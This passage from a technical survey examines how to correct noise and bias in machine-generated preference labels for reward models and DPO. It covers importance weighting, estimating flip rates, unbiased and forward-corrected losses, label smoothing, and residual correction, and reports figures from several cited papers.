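Shen and colleagues attribute RMBoost's success to its β, which they say is closer to 1. They reach this conclusion by cancelling Pr(l) against Pr∗(l|x, y₁, y₂) in both formulas for generated pairs. To justify the cancellation, they argue that one can make both labels equally common by adding a copy of every pair with the responses and the label swapped.

Swapping the order of the responses balances the labels over the whole dataset but not for a given pair. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, the human probability of a label for A is 0.8 in either order, not 0.5. In the example with good and bad responses, the cancellation gives β values of 2.56 and 0.16 instead of the correct 1.6 and 0.4.

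The same step would also make RLAIF look perfect, because setting every human probability to 0.5 in the earlier formula for symmetric noise gives β = 1 at any flip rate. The argument against RLAIF depends on β becoming very large when a label is wrong, so the label term can't be dropped for the other two methods. If an RMBoost prompt requests a worse response but the model produces a better one, Pr∗ is close to zero and β also becomes very large.

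Such failures may be common. Shen and colleagues used an RLAIF judge to check the finished pairs and discarded those where it disagreed with the chosen label. This removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but fewer than 5% of RLCD's. Some of the disagreements were presumably the judge's mistakes. Filtering can also add bias, because a judge that favours long responses would discard correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter response is better. The filter made little difference, raising accuracy on QA Feedback from 67.41% to 67.97%.

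Shen and colleagues also plotted the distribution of β for RMBoost and RLCD. The median was closer to 1 for RMBoost, which they take as evidence of a less biased training objective. The plot shows only the factor for the responses, after the label terms have cancelled, so it doesn't measure label error. It omits RLAIF, whose response factor is 1 by construction. RLAIF would have ranked first by this measure, although its reward models usually ranked last.

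RMBoost's β values also had a wider spread, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a sign of more diverse responses. But the spread also determines how large the bias can be. When the synthetic data cover no pairs or labels outside the clean distribution, β averages 1 over clean data, and the error in the risk is its covariance with the loss:

R′ − R = Cov(β, L), which can't exceed sd(β) × sd(L) in size.

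A median β of 1 doesn't limit this error. If β is 1 for 80% of clean examples, 0 for 10% and 2 for the remaining 10%, the median is still 1, but training ignores a tenth of the human distribution and counts another tenth twice. A large β doesn't show that responses are diverse either, since a method that kept producing the same unusual response would also have a large β.

Shen and colleagues used β only as a diagnostic. They never weighted a training example by 1/β, so their experiments test ways of generating data, not importance re-weighting.

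### When the policy moves away from the training data

Response shift also arises during reinforcement learning. Developers usually train the reward model on responses from the starting model, π₁. As the policy learns, its responses change, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) corrects for this with importance weights, without new responses or labels.

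If πᵢ is the current policy, the weight on a labelled pair is

w = [πᵢ(y₁|x) πᵢ(y₂|x)] / [π₁(y₁|x) π₁(y₂|x)].

The weight is high for pairs that the current policy would be more likely to generate. Here the label probabilities cancel because the same labeller judges the same pair in the numerator and the denominator, so the weight can't correct label errors. Recovering the human-labelled risk would also require multiplying w by the label correction Pr∗/Pr′.

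The weights are needed even with unlimited data, because a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly is fitted to minimize error on the starting model's responses, and that fit may be poor for the current policy's. Ackermann and colleagues prove a consistency theorem for these weights like Liu and Tao's, with an error bound that also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

The weight on a response pair can be very large. If two responses have 50 tokens each and the new policy makes every token 10% more probable, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. This prevents a few pairs from dominating, but it also removes almost all of the correction.

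The researchers alternate between training the policy with reinforcement learning and retraining the reward model on the weighted pairs. After each round of reinforcement learning, they also change the Kullback-Leibler penalty to keep the policy close to its latest version instead of the starting model. They use a large reward model (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) in place of human judgement to label the pairs and score the results.

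On TL;DR, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained in the standard way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The new procedure raised this to 71.4% after two rounds and 73.6% after three, averaged over three runs. Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, Pythia's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra computation was modest, with one comparison taking 653 minutes instead of 549.

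Most of the improvement may come from moving the penalty. In a single-run comparison, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, the full two-round procedure raised it to 68.6%, and a third round raised it to 71.7%. Stronger weights didn't clearly help. Across powers from 0.001 to 0.03, win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.4% without a trend, compared with 64.4% for standard training.

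The clearest evidence for the weights themselves comes from a small artificial problem in which the policy chose points on a plane and the researchers used the weights at full strength. The original reward model soon became inaccurate, and the policy stopped improving. With re-weighting, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. This result may not carry over to language models, because choosing a point doesn't involve multiplying a long chain of token probabilities.

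Computing the weights also requires the probability of every training response under the model that wrote it, which developers rarely have for older public datasets. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes an alternative, DIAL, which continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, policies trained this way learned faster and reached a higher true reward than those trained with a fixed reward model.

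## How are noise rates and weights estimated?

The correction weight for a machine label depends on the probability p̃ that the machine gives that label and on the flip rate ε. Developers can measure p̃ by collecting enough machine labels. The flip rate also depends on what people would have chosen, so estimating it requires either human labels or an assumption about them.

### Why machine labels can't reveal their own error rate

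Suppose a machine prefers response A to response B on 68% of similar pairs. Perhaps 80% of people prefer A and the machine flips a fifth of the labels. Or perhaps 68% of people prefer A and the machine makes no errors at all. Everyone might even prefer A, with the machine flipping 32% of the labels. All three explanations predict the same machine labels, but they need different weights:

| People who prefer A | Flip rate | Weight on A labels | Weight on B labels | Correct reward gap |
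|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.18 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 32% | 1.47 | 0 | unlimited |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A larger dataset doesn't solve it, because the three explanations fit any number of machine labels equally well.

The labels do set an upper limit on the flip rate ε. Symmetric flips give every label a probability of at least ε, so ε can't exceed 0.32 here. Developers need a further assumption to estimate ε itself.

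The Bradley-Terry model can supply one. In the earlier example with three responses, 20% noise shrank the two smaller reward gaps from 2 to 0.99 each, and the gap between the best and worst responses from 4 to 1.32. The two smaller gaps then sum to 1.98, which no longer matches the larger one. If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, only a correction with ε = 0.2 makes the gaps add up again. But real preferences follow the model only roughly, and any departure from it would look like noise. The method also misses systematic bias. The length-biased judge described earlier fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so its gaps already add up and the estimated flip rate would be zero.

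### Examples with a certain answer

Liu and Tao instead assume that the clean label is certain for some examples, often called anchor examples. If everyone prefers A, every machine label for B is a flip, so the machine's probability of choosing B on that pair is exactly ε. No label on any other pair can have a lower probability, so the estimate of ε is the lowest p̃ in the dataset. With two flip rates, the lowest probability of a positive label gives ρ₋ and the lowest probability of a negative label gives ρ₊.

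Liu and Tao consider the assumption mild for ordinary classification, where some examples lie far from the boundary between the classes, but preferences are often more contested. Suppose the true flip rate is 20% and 5% of people prefer the worse response even in the clearest pair in the data. The lowest p̃ is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. If ε is estimated as 0.23, the correction treats that 95% majority as unanimous and exaggerates the other majorities too. A pair that 80% of people agree on gets a reward gap of 1.61 instead of 1.39. If the clearest pair were split 67 to 33, the estimated flip rate would be 40%, twice the true rate.

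Even genuine anchors may be unrepresentative, because the pairs that everyone agrees on are usually the easiest to judge. A machine might be wrong on 2% of these pairs and 25% of close ones. The flip rate estimated from the anchors would then be 2%, and the close pairs would get almost no correction.

A judge that gives the same verdict every time it sees a pair causes a similar problem. The lowest p̃ is then close to zero, so the method estimates almost no noise, however often the judge is wrong.

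### Estimating the machine's probabilities

The anchor method also needs accurate values of p̃. Liu and Tao had only one noisy label per example, so they had to estimate p̃ from examples with similar features. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest way to estimate p̃ is to train a probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression, on the noisy labels. Liu and Tao found that this "did not perform well" and left out the results. A Bradley-Terry reward model is a classifier of this kind, since σ of its reward gap is an estimate of p̃. Liu and Tao warn that such a classifier can be badly wrong if the true probabilities don't have the logistic form, and under symmetric noise they don't. In the three-response example, the machine chose C over A 21% of the time, but the best-fitting reward model predicted 17%, which is too low because the true p̃ can't be below the flip rate of 20%.

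The second way is kernel density estimation. By Bayes' rule, p̃ equals the density of examples with a given label at a point, times the overall share of that label, divided by the density of all examples there. The method estimates each density from the number of nearby examples. The resulting estimate converges to the true p̃ as the data grows, but it needs a great deal of data when there are many features, and a reward model can have thousands of them.

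The third way, density ratio estimation, estimates the ratio of the two densities directly, which is easier than estimating each density separately. Liu and Tao used a version called KLIEP for most of their experiments.

They tested the anchor method by flipping known shares of labels in small datasets. For comparison, they also chose flip rates by cross-validation, which tries many rates and keeps those whose classifier is most accurate on held-out data. In these four tests, both true rates were 20%:

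| Data | Anchor estimates (ρ₊, ρ₋) | Cross-validation (ρ₊, ρ₋) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | 21.3%, 23.0% | 42.4%, 35.2% |
| Synthetic, 20 features | 21.4%, 22.6% | 42.5%, 44.5% |
| Heart disease, 270 examples | 12.1%, 13.1% | 11.0%, 26.0% |
| Diabetes, 768 examples | 13.5%, 21.5% | 13.8%, 16.8% |

Liu and Tao blame the errors on the real data partly on a lack of anchors and partly on the difficulty of tuning KLIEP. The second cause must be more important for the heart data, because the estimates there are too low and a lack of anchors can only raise the lowest true p̃.

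The estimated rates were still useful for classification. Across four types of classifier, re-weighting with them raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points over no correction. Re-weighting with the cross-validated rates did slightly better, although those rates were often further from the true ones. A classifier can tolerate a poor estimate of the flip rate because it only has to put each probability on the right side of one half, whereas a reward model also has to learn the size of each reward gap.

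Developers who use a language model as the judge can obtain p̃ more easily than Liu and Tao could. They can read it from the judge's output probabilities or estimate it by asking the judge the same question many times, but they still have to find out what people prefer.

### Counting errors on double-labelled pairs

The most direct way to estimate ε is to have people label some of the machine-labelled pairs. Each pair needs labels from several people, because a disagreement between the machine and one person may only reflect a difference of opinion. Developers can then treat the majority label as the clean label and count how often the machine's label differs from it.

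A small panel's majority vote doesn't always match the true majority preference. If 80% of people prefer A, a panel of three picks B about 10% of the time and a panel of five about 6% of the time. On such pairs, a machine that contradicts the true majority 25% of the time would appear wrong about 30% of the time against panels of three and about 28% against panels of five.

The estimated flip rate is also subject to sampling error. Suppose the machine contradicts the majority on 50 of 200 double-labelled pairs. The estimated flip rate is 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 31%. The correction multiplies the distance between a preference share and one half by 1/(1 − 2ε), which ranges from 1.6 to 2.6 over that interval. If the machine chooses A on 65% of a group of pairs, the corrected share is between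 74% and 89%, and the reward gap is between 1.06 and 2.14.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs. With 800 pairs, the multiplier lies between about 1.8 and 2.3. A noisier machine needs many more pairs. At a flip rate of 40%, for example, the multiplier could be anywhere between 3 and 16 with 200 pairs.

Using the majority verdict as the clean label also changes what the reward model learns. Re-weighting then recovers the risk on majority verdicts, so a 60–40 split counts the same as a unanimous choice. Developers who want to preserve the size of the majority can estimate ε from agreement rates instead. Let H be the rate at which two people agree and C the rate at which the machine agrees with one person. Since symmetric noise shrinks every preference towards one half by the factor 1 − 2ε, averaging over pairs gives

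2C − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2H − 1), so ε = ½ [1 − (2C − 1)/(2H − 1)].

If 80% of people prefer A on every pair and the machine flips 20% of the labels, then H is 0.68, C is 0.608, and the formula returns the correct flip rate of 0.2. Two human labels per pair are enough if there are many pairs.

The formula can also show that the noise isn't symmetric. On MT-Bench, when ties are excluded, experts agree with each other about 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 agrees with them 83.6% of the time. If those two figures are comparable, the estimated flip rate is an impossible −4%. Random flips can't make a machine agree with people more often than people agree with each other, but exaggerating the majority's preference can, and no value of ε gives the right weights for a judge that does this.

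### From one matrix to a rate for every example

Machine-learning researchers were using small trusted datasets to measure label noise well before language models were used as judges. In 2018, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained deep networks on severely corrupted labels by using trusted data to estimate a corruption matrix, which gives the probability of each noisy label for each clean one. With two labels, the matrix contains only the two flip rates and the two probabilities of no flip.

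A single matrix for the whole dataset can't show that a judge makes most of its mistakes on one type of response. Developers could divide the pairs into groups and estimate a rate for each, but splitting 200 double-labelled pairs into ten groups leaves 20 in each. At a flip rate of 25%, the confidence interval for a single group would run from about 6% to 44%.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise rates for feedback on single responses, such as likes, not for pairs. Each response x has two flip rates: μ(x), the probability that a good response gets a bad label, and ν(x), the probability that a bad response gets a good one. A neural network predicts these rates from each example's features, so that similar examples share information. Pan, Yang and colleagues note that flip rates which vary between examples generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, so they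 add a small set of examples with clean labels.

The method estimates them as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features, and a small network predicts μ and ν from them.
2. A formula uses these rates to undo the noise in each label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. The recovered label is (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). If both rates are 0.2, a 1 becomes 1.33 and a 0 becomes −0.33. These values look odd, but when 68% of the noisy labels are 1, they average to the correct 0.8.
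3. The method compares the recovered labels with the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one dataset to the other. A match is cheap when the two responses have similar features and similar labels.
4. Training adjusts the network's predicted rates to lower the total cost, and the four steps repeat.

A second network, the reward model, then learns from the noisy data with a loss that uses the estimated rates.

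Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates converge to the true ones under certain assumptions. The proof averages many noisy labels for the same response and clean label, but the algorithm gets only one label per response. Unless one of the estimated rates is zero, a single recovered label is a value like 1.33 or −0.33, never a clean 1 or 0. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

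For these experiments, the researchers converted the scores in three datasets into good and bad labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean, and flipped some of the others. The chance of a flip depended on the score that a separate model gave the response. They used R² to measure how well each reward model predicted unmodified test labels, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every response.

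| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Hendrycks's trusted-data method | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method (TrainRef) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual rates with a single rate removed about half to three-quarters of CleanRM's gain over no correction, depending on the dataset. Having clean labels seems to matter less than how a method uses them. An earlier method from the same group excludes suspicious labels and needs no clean ones, yet it reached 0.286 on HelpSteer, far above the trusted-data method.

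The clean set could be small. On UltraFeedback, at a flip rate of 20%, R² stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of the clean set, or about 1% of the training data. Better reward models also led to safer policies. A Qwen3-8B policy trained against CleanRM's reward model gave safe responses to 79% of HarmBench's adversarial prompts, compared with 67% without correction and 75% with TrainRef.

However, the noise was artificial, and its pattern came from a model's scores. A real judge's errors may be harder to predict from a response's features. For UltraFeedback, the "clean" labels come from GPT-4, not humans. Pan and colleagues leave extending the method to pairs for future work.

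### Estimating flips without clean labels

*When Human Preferences Flip* works with pairs and uses no clean labels. Its "flipping-aware" loss, from 2025, gives each pair its own flip rate ε(x) and adds it to the Bradley-Terry model. If p is the model's probability for the labelled preference, the loss is

L = −log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)].

The expression in brackets is the probability of the label after possible flips. A logistic regression predicts the flip rate ε(x) from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their rewards. Each feature is either the average of one of these quantities over the two responses or the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses doesn't change the flip rate.

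The new loss reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a low probability. In the earlier example of a model that favours A by a gap of 2, setting ε(x) to 0.2 cuts the effect of a B label from 0.88 to 0.23 and that of an A label from 0.12 to 0.09. At ε(x) = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 it counts as a label for the other response.

The researchers first train the policy for a while, because models tend to memorise wrong labels later in training. They then train the flip model on the partly trained policy's predictions, and after this warm-up they alternate between training the two.

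This procedure doesn't remove the identification problem. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the loss unchanged, so we can't tell from the labels whether the model or the labeller has the preferences backwards. The paper's theorem on estimating the flip rates assumes that the reward model or policy already gives the true human probabilities. In practice, the procedure needs the early policy to be roughly right. If the labels come from a length-biased judge, the policy may learn the bias during the warm-up. A biased reward with no flips then fits the judge's labels perfectly, and the loss doesn't favour the human preferences over it.

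The experiments don't test that case. The researchers used a logistic model to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as length, and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. They then trained policies with DPO or the flipping-aware loss and measured accuracy as how often the policies' implied rewards agreed with unmodified test labels. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, accuracy was 52% with DPO and 71% with the flipping-aware loss for Pythia-1B, and 65% and 79% for Llama 3.1 8B.

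The flip model used only length features in these tests, so it didn't match the simulated process exactly, but the flips still followed the kind of simple rule a logistic regression can learn. On the original UltraFeedback labels, with no flips added, the new loss raised Pythia's accuracy from 68% to 73%, but its win rate against the starting model didn't improve (66.9%, versus 67.0% for DPO). Accuracy on UltraFeedback again measures agreement with GPT-4.

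### When the estimated rate is wrong

Overestimating the flip rate is usually worse than underestimating it. In the running example, 80% of people prefer A and the true flip rate is 20%, so the correct gap is 1.39. If a developer assumes a rate of 10%, the model learns a gap of 0.97 and its human-labelled risk is 0.52, compared with 0.54 without any correction and 0.50 with the true rate. If the developer assumes 30%, the gap becomes 2.94 and the risk rises to 0.64, which is worse than making no correction. An assumed rate above 32% makes the weight on B labels negative. Setting that weight to zero removes those labels, and the gap grows without limit.

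Using one noise rate for every pair can help or hurt. In the CleanRM experiments, a single rate was much worse than individual rates but still better than no correction. *When Human Preferences Flip* tested rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for a fixed flip rate. On UltraFeedback with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, Pythia-1B was more accurate with rDPO than with plain DPO. At 40%, its accuracy with rDPO was 48%, below both plain DPO's 52% and random guessing. A fixed rate of 40% magnifies preferences by a factor of five, and in this test it would have magnified the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, because the flips fell on particular pairs.

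Estimating a flip rate for each example carries a different risk, since an estimate above 0.5 can reverse a correct label. One experiment used the flipping-aware loss on HH_Golden, a dataset whose preferred responses are easy to tell from the rejected ones, with 20% of the labels flipped. Removing the loss's warm-up lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%, depending on how often training switched between the two models. Plain DPO, which doesn't estimate flip rates, reached 84%.

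## What can be done by correcting the loss instead of weighting examples?

A developer who knows the flip rate ε but not p̃, the probability the machine assigned to its label, can change the loss function so that the loss on noisy labels either equals the original loss on clean labels on average or is minimized by the same reward model. A developer with a double-labelled set doesn't need ε either, and can measure the error in the machine-labelled loss and subtract it.

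### A loss with the right average

Natarajan and colleagues proposed an unbiased loss for ordinary classification in 2013. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied it to preference labels. It combines the loss on the label as given with the loss on the opposite label:

ℓ̂ = [(1 − ε) ℓ(observed) − ε ℓ(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the observed loss minus 0.33 times the reversed loss. In the running example, 80% of people prefer A and the machine labels A as better 68% of the time. The average coefficient on the loss for preferring A is therefore 0.68 × 1.33 − 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.8, and the coefficient on the loss for preferring B is 0.32 × 1.33 − 0.68 × 0.33 = 0.2. These match the human proportions, so the expected loss equals the human-labelled risk for every reward model. Developers can use this formula to train a separate reward model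 or a policy. Chowdhury and colleagues call the policy version robust DPO (rDPO).

With the Bradley-Terry loss, the formula becomes simpler. If g is the reward gap in favour of the labelled response, the reversed loss is exactly g larger than the observed one, which gives

ℓ̂ = ℓ(observed) − g × ε/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the second term is −g/3, so every label, right or wrong, pushes the gap in its own direction with an extra force of 1/3. When most labels are right, these extra pushes widen the gap on average, which cancels the shrinkage that flipped labels cause.

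The second term also removes the loss's lower limit. For a single label and a gap of 10, the ordinary loss is almost zero but the unbiased loss is −3.33, and the latter keeps falling as the gap grows. A network that memorises individual labels can therefore lower its training loss without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the network's output is bounded. In practice, developers need to impose a similar bound or stop training early.

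### Is it better than weighting?

The unbiased loss needs no estimate of p̃, but it gives the same result as weighting when the developer estimates p̃ from the share of A labels among similar pairs. That share multiplied by its weight is (share − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is also the average coefficient that the unbiased loss puts on A. Weights do better only if the developer has a more accurate estimate of p̃, for example from the judge's output probabilities.

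When p̃ is known exactly and the gap is at its correct value of 1.39, the unbiased loss on one label has a standard deviation of 1.08. The equivalent figure for exact weights divided by their average is 0.48, so the unbiased loss needs about five times as many labels to estimate the risk equally well. Its standard deviation rises to 3.4 at a flip rate of 40% and 6.9 at 45%, although the risk it estimates is only 0.50.

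Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps its variance bounded and doesn't change which policy is best. However, this also shrinks the differences in loss between good and bad policies by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. In their analysis of policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs on clean data. The same multiplier applied to detecting a majority preference.

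Errors in ε and systematic bias have the same effects here as they do with weights. The unbiased loss strengthens the length-biased judge's preference exactly as the weight formula did.

### Adding the noise to the prediction

Forward correction keeps the labels as they are and changes the prediction that the loss compares with them. If the reward model gives the labelled response a lead of g, it predicts that people would choose that response with probability σ(g). After flips, the label should appear with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(g), so the loss is

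L = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(g)].

In the running example, the best fit makes the predicted probability of an A label 0.68. This requires σ(g) = 0.8, which gives the correct gap of 1.39. The flipping-aware loss from *When Human Preferences Flip* is the same formula with a separate flip rate for each pair.

Chowdhury and colleagues consider it a drawback that this loss differs in expectation from the clean loss. The position of the minimum matters more for training, and it is correct whenever the reward model can represent human preferences. Forward correction also fixes the problem in the earlier example, where noisy reward gaps no longer added up, because it applies the noise after the Bradley-Terry model has combined the rewards. If the reward model can't represent human preferences, the two corrections lead to different compromises. The unbiased loss is meant to minimize the human-labelled risk,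 while forward correction is meant to predict the noisy labels as well as possible.

Forward correction is much less sensitive to individual labels. With ε = 0.2, the loss on a label always lies between 0.22 and 1.61, so a model can't gain much by memorising it. However, the loss is no longer convex, and a label that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect. If the prediction is wrong, the model will be slow to correct it.

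### Why label smoothing is not a correction

Label smoothing looks almost like the unbiased loss, but it adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

L = (1 − ε) ℓ(observed) + ε ℓ(reversed).

Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). In the running example, it trains the model towards a probability of 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61 for A. Smoothing in effect flips a fifth of the labels a second time, so this target is further from the human probability of 0.8 than the target of 0.68 in uncorrected training.

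The table compares the losses on this pair. The last two columns show how strongly a single label pushes the reward gap in its own direction when the model already favours A by 2.

| Loss | Probability of A learned | Gap learned | Push from an A label | Push from a B label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Unbiased | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Forward correction | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
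| Label smoothing | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.08 | 0.68 |

The negative push in the last row explains why smoothing can still be useful. Once the gap exceeds 1.39, an A label pushes it back down, so a model that memorises its labels can't produce enormous rewards. Smoothing would limit overconfidence in this way even on clean data.

### Tests of the corrected losses

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews from the IMDb website. The model, GPT-2 Large, saw the first 20 tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They trained one set of policies with DPO and another with a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning. The average rewards after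 training were:

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy, uncorrected | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy, unbiased loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss recovered all of the lost reward with DPO and about three-quarters of it with a reward model. Smoothing made DPO worse but helped the reward model, perhaps because it reduces memorisation and the reward model can still rank responses correctly with smaller gaps between their scores. This test was favourable to the unbiased loss because the labels were flipped at random and the task was simple enough for a perfect score.

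A harder test produced much smaller gains. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the policy's answer to each test prompt was safer than the preferred answer in the dataset. These are the shares of comparisons that the policies won:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Unbiased loss (rDPO) | Label smoothing (cDPO) | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
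|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 46.5% | 45.3% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 44.4% | 56.6% | 58.2% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 55.1% |

With flipped labels, rDPO beat plain DPO by only about one point, and each win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Each baseline's settings came from its original paper, so ε probably didn't match each flip rate, which would put rDPO at a disadvantage. The two best methods, Dr.DPO and CompassDPO, don't use a flip rate. Both reduce the influence of pairs with high losses. For a few pairs where the policy strongly contradicts the label, CompassDPO also mixes in the loss for the opposite label.

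The gain from rDPO was largest when no label flips had been added, so it may have little to do with correcting noise. On the larger Llama 3 8B, also without added flips, rDPO won 82.1% of comparisons, DPO 69.2% and cDPO 59.5%. This order matches how strongly each loss pushes the model toward a correct label. All three trained for only one pass over the data at the same low learning rate, so the stronger push may have trained the model further. The original labels also contain some mistakes, and correcting those could explain part of the difference.

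Neither experiment included errors that depend on the content of the responses. Such errors made rDPO less accurate than guessing in one test in *When Human Preferences Flip*.

### Subtracting the measured error

Residual correction doesn't require a model of the noise. The developer computes the average loss on N machine-labelled pairs, then uses n double-labelled pairs to measure how far that loss is off:

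corrected loss = average of ℓ(machine label) over N pairs − average of [ℓ(machine label) − ℓ(human label)] over n pairs.

If the double-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, the second average estimates the error in the first. The corrected loss therefore has the right expected value, however bad the machine's labels are. The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining many model predictions with a few true measurements.

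This method can correct for the length-biased judge, where the formula with a single ε failed. In a double-labelled sample of similar pairs, the developer would find that the judge chose the long response about 24 percentage points too often. Subtracting this excess brings the share back from 62% to 38% and the reward gap back to −0.5.

With the Bradley-Terry loss, double-labelled pairs on which the human and the machine agree add nothing to the correction. Each disagreement adds a push towards the human's choice. With 10,000 machine labels and 200 double-labelled pairs, one disagreement has 50 times the weight of a machine label in the loss. As with the unbiased loss, the push does not weaken as the reward gap grows, so a network that memorises the few disagreements can lower its loss without limit.

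The method also works when the judge gives the same verdict every time, a case that re-weighting can't correct. Suppose the judge always chooses A on a pair and 80% of people agree. The machine labels contribute ℓ(A) to the loss. Humans chose B on 20% of the double-labelled pairs, which adds a correction of 0.2 × [ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)]. The sum is 0.8 × ℓ(A) + 0.2 × ℓ(B), the human-labelled risk.

However, all the information about how people divide on that pair came from the human labels. The machine labels save human effort only if they help predict how people's choices differ from pair to pair. Suppose a reward model can learn only whether longer responses are better. People prefer the longer response on half of the pairs and the shorter one on the rest. The judge agrees with them on 90% of pairs and wrongly chooses the longer response on the other 10%. With 10,000 machine labels and 200 double-labelled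 pairs, residual correction estimates the share preferring longer responses with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and it would take about 530 human labels to match the corrected estimate.

If the judge instead disagreed on 30% of pairs, with errors equally common in both directions, the standard error would be 3.9 points, which is worse than without the judge's labels. Since judges typically agree with people on 70% to 85% of pairs, residual correction may not beat training on the human labels alone.

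### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply residual correction to DPO and call the result debiased DPO. The judge labels the human-labelled pairs too, and if these come from a different source, the method multiplies each residual by a response density ratio:

[π_M(y₁|x) π_M(y₂|x)] / [π_H(y₁|x) π_H(y₂|x)].

Here π_M is the model that wrote the responses in the machine-labelled data, and π_H is the model that wrote those in the human-labelled data. The ratio gives more weight to residuals on the kind of responses that the machine-labelled data contain. If π_H is unavailable, the developer has to estimate it, preferably on a separate part of the data. The ratio can become as extreme as the weights that Ackermann and colleagues had to raise to a very small power. Residual correction therefore needs a support condition for responses, though not for labels, because human labels can't correct the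 judge on responses unlike any that people have labelled.

The theory gives an upper bound on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one. Apart from constants, the bound is

(1/(τc)) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × e],

where v measures how flexible the policy class is, ν is the rate at which human and machine labels disagree, and e is the error in the estimated response ratio. The constant c is a lower limit on the ratio and on the starting model's probability of any response.

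The first term shrinks as the developer collects more machine labels, and the second as people label more pairs. With 100,000 machine labels, 1,000 double-labelled pairs and a disagreement rate of 20%, the second term is about 4.5 times as large as the first, so more machine labels would hardly help. The third term disappears if the response ratio is known. If the ratio must be estimated, more labels reduce this term only by improving the estimate. The estimation error matters less when the judge rarely disagrees with people.

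The bound shows what limits accuracy, but it is not useful for predicting a real model's accuracy. If each token in a 50-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and c can be no larger than that. The bound also counts ordinary variation as the judge's error, since even a perfect imitator often disagrees with individual people.

### Tests of debiased DPO

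In one test, Xia and colleagues had a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, write pairs of film reviews. GPT-4o-mini chose the more positive review in each pair, and its choices stood in for human labels. The researchers flipped 40% of these labels at random to imitate a poor judge, then restored the correct labels on a random 20% of the pairs. Uncorrected DPO trained on the resulting mixture, in which about a third of the labels were wrong. A sentiment classifier then compared each policy's reviews with the starting model's on 5,000 prompts. The uncorrected policy won 83.92% of the comparisons, the corrected one 93.30%, and one trained entirely on clean labels 96.14%, so the correction closed about three-quarters of the gap between the uncorrected and clean-label policies.

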